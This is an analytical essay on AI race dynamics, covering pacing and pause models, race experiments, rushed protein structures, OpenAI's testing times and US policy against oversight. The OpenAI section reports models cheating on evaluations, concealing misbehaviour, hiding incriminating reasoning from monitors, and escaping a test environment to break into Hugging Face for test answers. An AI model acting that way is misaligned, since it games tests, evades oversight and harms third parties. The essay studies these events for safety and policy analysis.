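The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and never respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). As in Carlsmith's picture, a safety threshold rises over time, here at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. Pacing, or limiting development speed so that safety work can keep up, means moving at speed *g* in this model.

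A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Whether the two can hold back depends on the effective hazard, λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they cannot sustain pacing, because even racing together pays better.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, each will pace if the other does and race if the other does.
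- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

In the middle range, which resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a race can continue even though both sides would prefer to pace. Companies are also more likely to race if they think the danger is small. The model counts only the companies' own lost profits, so executives who cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to hold back.

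Pacing requires the leader to give up its whole lead, though. The leader slows to the speed of the safety threshold or pauses while the follower keeps racing, and they advance together only once the follower has caught up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. A company that believed it would handle AI more safely than its rival would be reluctant to give up its lead, but the model doesn't account for that belief.

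Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Suppose each company sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a delay *L*. A company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises too high, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, could work inside companies and report on unreleased models.

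*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops cannot restart. The paper begins with remarks from January 2026 by Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In the model, if companies can see immediately when a rival stops, they will all stop at or before a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes, because a company that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time.

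Faster detection doesn't always help. If each company suspects that its rival might never stop, it may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring reduces the downside of waiting, which can break an agreement to stop early. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a common rule is harder to impose on countries, and one country may be less careful than the other. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) allows for both problems. In its model, a follower starts six months behind the leader and gains safety knowledge half as fast. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying.

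Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, it therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's estimate, and Gan worked backwards from it to find *u*. The model's estimate that copying provides about 80% of the follower's initial progress is therefore not a measurement.

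In this model, the global risk is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a 12-month pause by both. This supports using a lead to pause even without the rival's agreement. A joint pause can last longer, though, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7%.

But these figures assume that all danger ends when either country completes its takeoff, for example because the winner prevents the other from causing a disaster. If the loser continues and remains dangerous, the risk is 79% even after a 24-month joint pause. The benefit of a pause thus depends on how well the winner can limit the danger from its rival, which safety research at home doesn't determine.

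The rival also changes the best time to slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, but in Gan's model, two rules that cause one lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe while raising the world's. One rule caps the risk a company may run each month, and the other bars companies from using their newest models for AI research. The late slowdown lets the follower catch up when its AI is very capable but less safe than the leader's. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work spread the delay more evenly over time.

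A joint pause also becomes harder to enforce over time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can advance faster. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating, and more intensive inspection costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These cutoffs depend on invented values for survival and strategic control, and Gan acknowledges there is no evidence for choosing them.

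A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so limiting the follower's supply of chips could give the leader more time to pause. Better security could do the same by making models harder to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet keep out state hackers, so racing to superhuman AI might let China steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a longer lead than racing would.

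## Experiments and field data on competition and caution

In the models in the last two sections, developers weigh the value of winning against the danger of a disaster and choose whatever serves them best. People under pressure may be more or less careful than this. Evidence on their behavior comes from an experiment with paid volunteers, a study of structural biologists and a series of tabletop games.

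### A race game for small stakes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a race model of the kind Han and colleagues had studied mathematically into an online game. Participants ran imaginary companies and raced in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

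Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if only one chose Unsafe, 2.4 for that player and 0.6 for the other. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

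These rules made small risks very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, they give each player the following expected points:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

With a maximum of 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two who always choose Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a Safe rival, and it adds little risk. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% reduces the expected gain from that move by only 4 points, from 44 to 40.

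Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices.

The share was 64% in the 10% group, but this is weak evidence that players respond to risk. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

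The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for other patterns after their hypotheses had failed. They ran regressions on 2,888 choices by 338 participants. One of the two full versions of the regression accounts for each player's first-round choice.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient is 0.640 (p = 0.001) when the model leaves out the first-round choice and 0.607 (p = 0.002) when it includes it, so the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after an opponent's Unsafe choice. These figures apply to players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe themselves.

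Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than players' reactions to each other, since two players in a generally reckless pair will both choose Unsafe often. The preregistered model gives each pair its own baseline, and its coefficient is only 0.282, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies with high payoffs spread. Always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. But the model fits the players' behaviour best when payoffs have almost no influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that many of the players' choices were close to random.

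### Whether being ahead made players careful

The safer-hands argument depends on leaders using their lead to be cautious. In the experiment, each step of lead was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe next only when both players had just chosen Safe. The coefficient is −0.238 in the regression without the first-round choice (p = 0.113, not significant) and −0.296 in the regression with it (p = 0.048, barely significant). Under the larger estimate, a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level would do so 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

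After other moves the pattern weakens or reverses. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of each step of lead:

| Players' last moves | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Players who were ahead and had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. When only the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a lead made almost no difference. These estimates are imprecise, but they show that "leaders are careful" is too simple a reading of the data. Regressions that estimate the effect of a lead without accounting for the players' last moves give small positive coefficients (0.106 and 0.065), neither significant.

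This partly supports the case for a lead. A leader tended to stay careful while its rival did. But the player behind was more likely to take a risk, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a laggard gambles to catch up. After it did, the leader was more likely to take a risk too. A country that pulled ahead might therefore become more careful only until its rival took a risk.

The rules of the game probably produced part of this pattern. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a leader had more to lose from another Unsafe move than a player far behind. In a real AI race, a disaster could also harm the loser. Shared danger might make people more careful, because they would also be risking other people's lives, or less careful, because their own restraint would not protect them from a reckless rival. The experiment can't show which, because each player's risk fell on that player alone.

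Players could get ahead in the game only by taking risks. A player who was one step ahead had chosen Unsafe two more times than the opponent, and winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. The experiment therefore shows how people behave with a lead they gained by taking risks, but not how they would behave with one that came from better chips or more talent, which is the kind of lead the stronger version of the safer-hands argument relies on.

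The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5, so an executive who could lose a company might behave quite differently.

### Rushed protein structures

Scientists race for much larger rewards, because the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this competition affects structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field is unusually well suited to such a study because its researchers deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of quality.

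Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists set aside for checking, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein.

Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if, when the first team's structure became public, a second team had already deposited its own structure of the same or a very similar protein. This misses many cases in which scientists feared a rival who never appeared. Because important proteins attract more rivals, Hill and Stein also estimated each project's "potential", meaning how many citations a scientist could have expected from it, based on facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

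Projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to end in a race than projects near the bottom (the 10th percentile). Scientists also finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical project length of 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. That loss is large enough to matter in practice, because drug designers need fairly precise structures, and about 35% of those from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough by one common standard.

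When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because more careless scientists choose more important proteins. Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the effect on quality by only a tenth.

Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. Ordinary laboratories' work was about as good as theirs on unimportant proteins but worse on important ones. With these groups as the baseline, competition made high-potential projects over four months faster and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

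The structural-genomics groups were also faster overall, by more than a year on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. But they took slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while their competitors took less time on the important ones. Speed alone did not make the structural-genomics groups' work worse.

Projects that actually ended in a race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein attribute this to their imperfect measure of races, since scientists respond to the rivals they expect. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if competition is the only reason human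 proteins differ in quality.

### What scientists say they would cut

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that there was almost certainly no rival. The 309 who answered expected to need 17 months without a rival and 11 months with one.

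However, the scientists planned to drop few of their checks. An index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, fell by only 3.4%, though the more substantial precautions fell by 5% to 10%. If these answers are honest, scientists in a race keep most of their checks but do the project in about two-thirds of the time. For AI, this would make a list of completed tests weak evidence of whether competition has affected safety, because a company can run every test but spend less time on each.

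The survey reached other fields too, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, and drew 8,237 complete responses. Scientists in every field said they would work faster against a rival, and those in nearly every field said they would do fewer checks. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### From laboratories to AI companies

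Hill and Stein name conditions under which their results should apply to another field, and AI meets them to different degrees:

- **Researchers agree on which projects are valuable.** AI companies clearly do, since they compete to build more capable models for many of the same customers.
- **Coming second is costly.** This is less certain. A company that releases a model two months late can still sell it, whereas a biologist who publishes second has lost most of the credit. The penalty would be much larger if the first company to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage.
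- **More time produces better work.** Much safety testing probably meets this condition. It might fail for alignment, if progress there depends on an occasional breakthrough and not on steady effort.

The study also bears on a weak assumption in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, that a race doesn't bring in enough extra resources to make up for the lost time. The most promising protein projects attracted slightly larger teams (about 4.75 scientists per structure instead of 4.5), but the quality was still lower. AI companies can add staff and computing power on a much larger scale, so the protein result is only limited evidence about them.

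Mistakes in AI may also be harder to correct than in structural biology. Other biologists later improved many of the rushed structures and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. If a company released a model that caused a catastrophe, nobody could repair the damage by redoing the work.

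The biologists' behaviour supports the claim that competition reduces care, but it doesn't show that having a lead restores care, because Hill and Stein did not measure who was ahead. The structural-genomics groups were more careful with important proteins because they had less to gain from winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having less to gain is closer to lower enmity than to a longer lead. This suggests that reducing what developers gain by coming first could protect safety even if the gap between them stayed small.

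### Leaders in tabletop games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about possible AI futures, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players made decisions about powerful AI, which neither of the previous two studies asked people to do.

No team in those games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies left safety work until the very end. Runners-up often attacked the leader, and Katzke and Futerman fear that a long American lead would provoke the same response.

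If real leaders behaved this way, a longer lead would add little safety. But the evidence is much weaker than 43 games might suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game, and had written forms for only 17 of the games. Players may also have been less cautious than real leaders, because pausing meant missing part of an exciting game and causing a catastrophe did them no real harm.

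## Testing time at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish how long they test a model, so it is hard to tell whether competition affects them as it affected the biologists Hill and Stein studied. The best-documented case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Figures for several models since GPT-4 are available from its employees, outside testers and the company's own documents. News reports have presented these figures as evidence that the AI race has cut testing from months to days.

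The figures cover different kinds of testing, though. OpenAI's staff test for dangerous abilities, while red teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Independent groups such as METR run their own evaluations, often on a nearly finished model. The same model can get a week of one kind and months of another.

### Six months, one week, a few days

GPT-4, released in 2023, got six months of testing, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

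OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Post cited three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The testing took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the schedule had been "squeezed". OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

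GPT-4o got more than a week of testing. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers had worked on successive versions from early March to late June 2024. About two months of that work came before the May launch. OpenAI reportedly squeezed only the testing for catastrophic risks into a week, though that is the testing that matters most to the safer-hands argument.

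*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) recounts that eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, told the Financial Times they had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. City AM adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and that one of them called this "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated safety framework that the company had published a few days after the story appeared.

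Almost all of this evidence is anonymous testimony, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. Insiders may also see only part of the process. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that this made it hard to know what OpenAI had promised to do or whether it had done it.

### What outside testers were given

Signed reports from outside evaluators don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 for one week before its release in early 2025. For o3, released that April, METR had access for three weeks, according to a METR summary reproduced by PulseAugur, and the work "spanned 15 days", according to OpenAI's system card. For GPT-5, released in August, METR had four weeks. These increases came in the same year that the Financial Times reported the cuts. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* called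 the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward, partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about the model.

METR thought that its time with o3 was short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes its warning that it had used only simple software to let the model act on its own, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. A tester with less time to find out what a model can do will usually underestimate it, and a developer that relies on the result may decide that the model needs fewer safeguards than it does.

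Good figures for 2026 are scarce. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not been able to verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI replied that its own external red teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious, verified method of getting hacking help from it.

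METR (2026) listed in detail what OpenAI gave it for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning, but not how many days it had. The evaluation also shows why days are a poor measure, since testers may learn less from two weeks with a model like Sol than they did from two weeks with o3. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In 2025 it caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts and counted successful cheating as failure. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it threw those attempts out. METR didn't regard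 any of these as a robust measurement.

The only figure for testing time on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes from MindStudio, a software vendor. MindStudio wrote that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had roughly three days to test the model. This figure needs confirmation because a vendor's blog is a weaker source than an evaluator's report.

| Model | Reported time | What it covers | Source | OpenAI's reply, if any |
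|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Safety testing | Financial Times, via City AM | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks | Washington Post, via Washington Examiner | Stressful, but no corners cut |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Early March to late June | Outside red teaming, partly after launch | OpenAI | – |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | One week | METR's access | METR | – |
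| New models, as of April 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Staff and outside evaluations | Financial Times, via City AM | Pointed to its updated framework |
| o3 (April 2025) | Three weeks' access, 15 days' work | METR's evaluation | METR, via PulseAugur; OpenAI | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Four weeks | METR's access | METR | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | No figure | AISI could not verify the final safeguards | Transformer | Its own red teaming confirmed them |
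| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | No figure | METR's evaluation | METR | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About three days | Apollo Research's evaluation | MindStudio (weak source) | – |

The six-month figure covers a company's whole testing effort, while the 15-day figure covers only one outside group's share, so the difference between them doesn't establish a twelvefold cut in testing time. The Financial Times's sources made the fairest comparison, between their own past and present deadlines, but they gave only rough figures.

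Outside testers also depend on the company's goodwill. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public summary. METR did not change its conclusions in response to their review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as "robust formal oversight".

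### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company's spokesperson pointed to, sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

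The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI require less of itself because of what a rival does. It has four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. It must judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
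4. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to stay safer than its rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 30% and still be safer than the rival.

Absolute safety therefore depends on the second condition. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little extra harm. This is plausible for misuse, but much less so for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger from the first. Several developers could also each decide that their own contribution was too small to matter and together add a great deal of risk.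 OpenAI also makes the judgement itself, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group that the company's leadership can overrule.

The clause applies to any rival, American or Chinese. An open-weight model with High capability would be an obvious trigger, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

OpenAI has not clearly used the clause. It judged that o3 did not reach High in any category, so there were no High-level requirements to lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stronger safeguards than before for GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach Critical. But a rival's conduct can influence decisions without the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' models, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have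 to announce this publicly.

The clause concerns safeguards, so it can't explain why tests got shorter. But it does show that OpenAI expected competition to pressure its standards and wrote down in advance how far it might relax them.

### The Hugging Face incident and a delayed release

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal test answers. Several experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

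The public evidence doesn't establish that rushed testing caused the incident. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that the incident exposed vulnerabilities in its controls on training and evaluation. To show that haste was the cause, an investigator would have to find that OpenAI went ahead to keep to a schedule, and that it either knew of those vulnerabilities or would have found them with more time.

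Testers had noticed the relevant behaviour. In a report dated 26 June, METR described Sol cheating on tests, concealing misbehaviour and, in internal incidents, trying to get around restrictions. METR found this partly reassuring, because it meant OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to share it. Within weeks, Sol was involved in a break-in at another company. Longer tests would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on the results.

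OpenAI did then slow down. In early August it delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It also paused the training of Astra's successors for two weeks, resuming on 28 August, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Astra had to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it widely inside the company, and OpenAI paused any work with the model that didn't meet the new rules until the work complied. Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

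Astra, the new model, behaved better than Sol in some tests. In a simulation of the July incident, Sol tried to get into neighbouring servers 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI warned in a note added to the system card six days after release that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability". Astra was also better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which monitors rely on to catch misbehaviour.

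This episode counts against the strongest form of the self-undermining argument, that a company in a close race can't slow down at all. OpenAI delayed its flagship model while competing with Anthropic and Google. But it did so after a public failure and under heavy outside pressure. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, and members of Congress were demanding answers. The delay is better evidence that oversight can make a racing company pause than that OpenAI would have paused by itself.

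The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI could train the next version, GPT-6.1, largely within a week, and that pauses in training would not mean very much if developers were willing to move that fast.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI says testing takes less time because it has become more efficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. Under the framework, every covered model goes through these tests. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming, follow only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. A computer can run in hours what might take people weeks, so a shorter testing period can still include as much testing.

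But automation and competition are compatible explanations. OpenAI automated its tests because it was releasing models more often, and competition is one likely reason for that. Automated tests are also better at repeating known checks than at finding unforeseen problems. The framework itself treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Another possibility is that many new models are small updates that need less testing than GPT-4 did. This fits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, in line with the existing trend. It fits o3 less well, because o3 exceeded the abilities METR had projected from earlier trends. It fits GPT-6.2 Astra badly, because that model, which came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, was OpenAI's first public release to reach High capability for AI self-improvement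 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Updates are also getting quicker to make. If Mowshowitz is right in *GPT-6 Astra* that training one takes a week, a month of testing would take several times as long as the training, and the temptation to shorten the testing would grow even if no rival were close.

A company can also save time by testing for fewer dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in its April 2025 framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies.

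If competition is part of the explanation, China may not be the competitor that matters. City AM names three American companies, Google, Meta and xAI, as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also mentions DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models. But GPT-4o's testing was squeezed into a week in spring 2024, well before DeepSeek reached the frontier. American competition was apparently enough to cause that, so a longer lead over China might not have given OpenAI's testers more time.

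OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing, for each model, when it fixed the final version, when each test began and ended, when testers asked for more time, and whether the release date moved. If tests got shorter because updates were small, the models with the biggest jumps in ability should still get months of testing. If tests got shorter because of competition, testing should shrink when a rival is about to launch, however big the jump, and release dates should stay fixed even when testers object. The dates of American and Chinese launches would help show which rivals OpenAI was responding to.

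Evaluators could check the quick automated tests by spending several months on a model that had passed them and counting the serious faults they missed. OpenAI's framework already provides for periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, so the company would mainly need to let outsiders run some of them and publish the results.

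## Competition with China as an argument against US oversight

Governments can supplement AI developers' own tests by requiring reports, audits or outside testing. American officials have often rejected such rules, arguing that they might help China catch up. In 2025 and 2026 they used this argument mostly against rules that did not exist yet. They removed one important federal requirement and tried several times to block state laws, but some new forms of oversight grew in the same period.

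### Federal and state rules in 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Companies could still share their test results, but the government had lost its main way of requiring them to.

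Republicans in Congress then tried to block state AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. On 1 July the Senate struck the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about frontier safety, because many opponents were defending state laws that protect children or musicians. But the China argument had failed to save the ban, and the states remained free to legislate.

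Three weeks later, the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). It opens with a statement from Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan directed federal agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. It did not repeal any safety requirements on developers, because the main one was no longer in force.

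The same plan expanded the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, by having it evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. CAISI had been the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration dropped "safety" from its name. The administration therefore kept federal testing and justified it as part of the competition. But CAISI tested American companies' models under voluntary agreements, whereas Biden's order had required reporting.

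In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety policy, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban on release.

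Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, about a week after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The White House announced the order under the heading *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Trump argued in the order that the United States was racing adversaries for supremacy and that excessive state regulation stood in the way. He told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws he considered onerous.

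But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026. Only Congress or the courts could override state laws. The White House (2026) later proposed a national framework, but Congress had not enacted it by July.

The order's example of a harmful law was Colorado's act against discrimination by AI systems, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Arguments about the burden of state AI laws often group anti-discrimination laws with laws on catastrophic risk, although their costs are very different.

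### Answers to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not name any. According to Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026), he said the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president".

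House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would "lose the race to China" if it hurried into emergency regulation. He wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety and proposed a meeting with them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Each company could, but a law would spare it the risk of being the only one to slow down.

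A few days before the calls for a slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 15 September he told Congress that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of closed American ones, and that the United States needed more open-source AI of its own to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Releasing more open-source models could itself reduce safety, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

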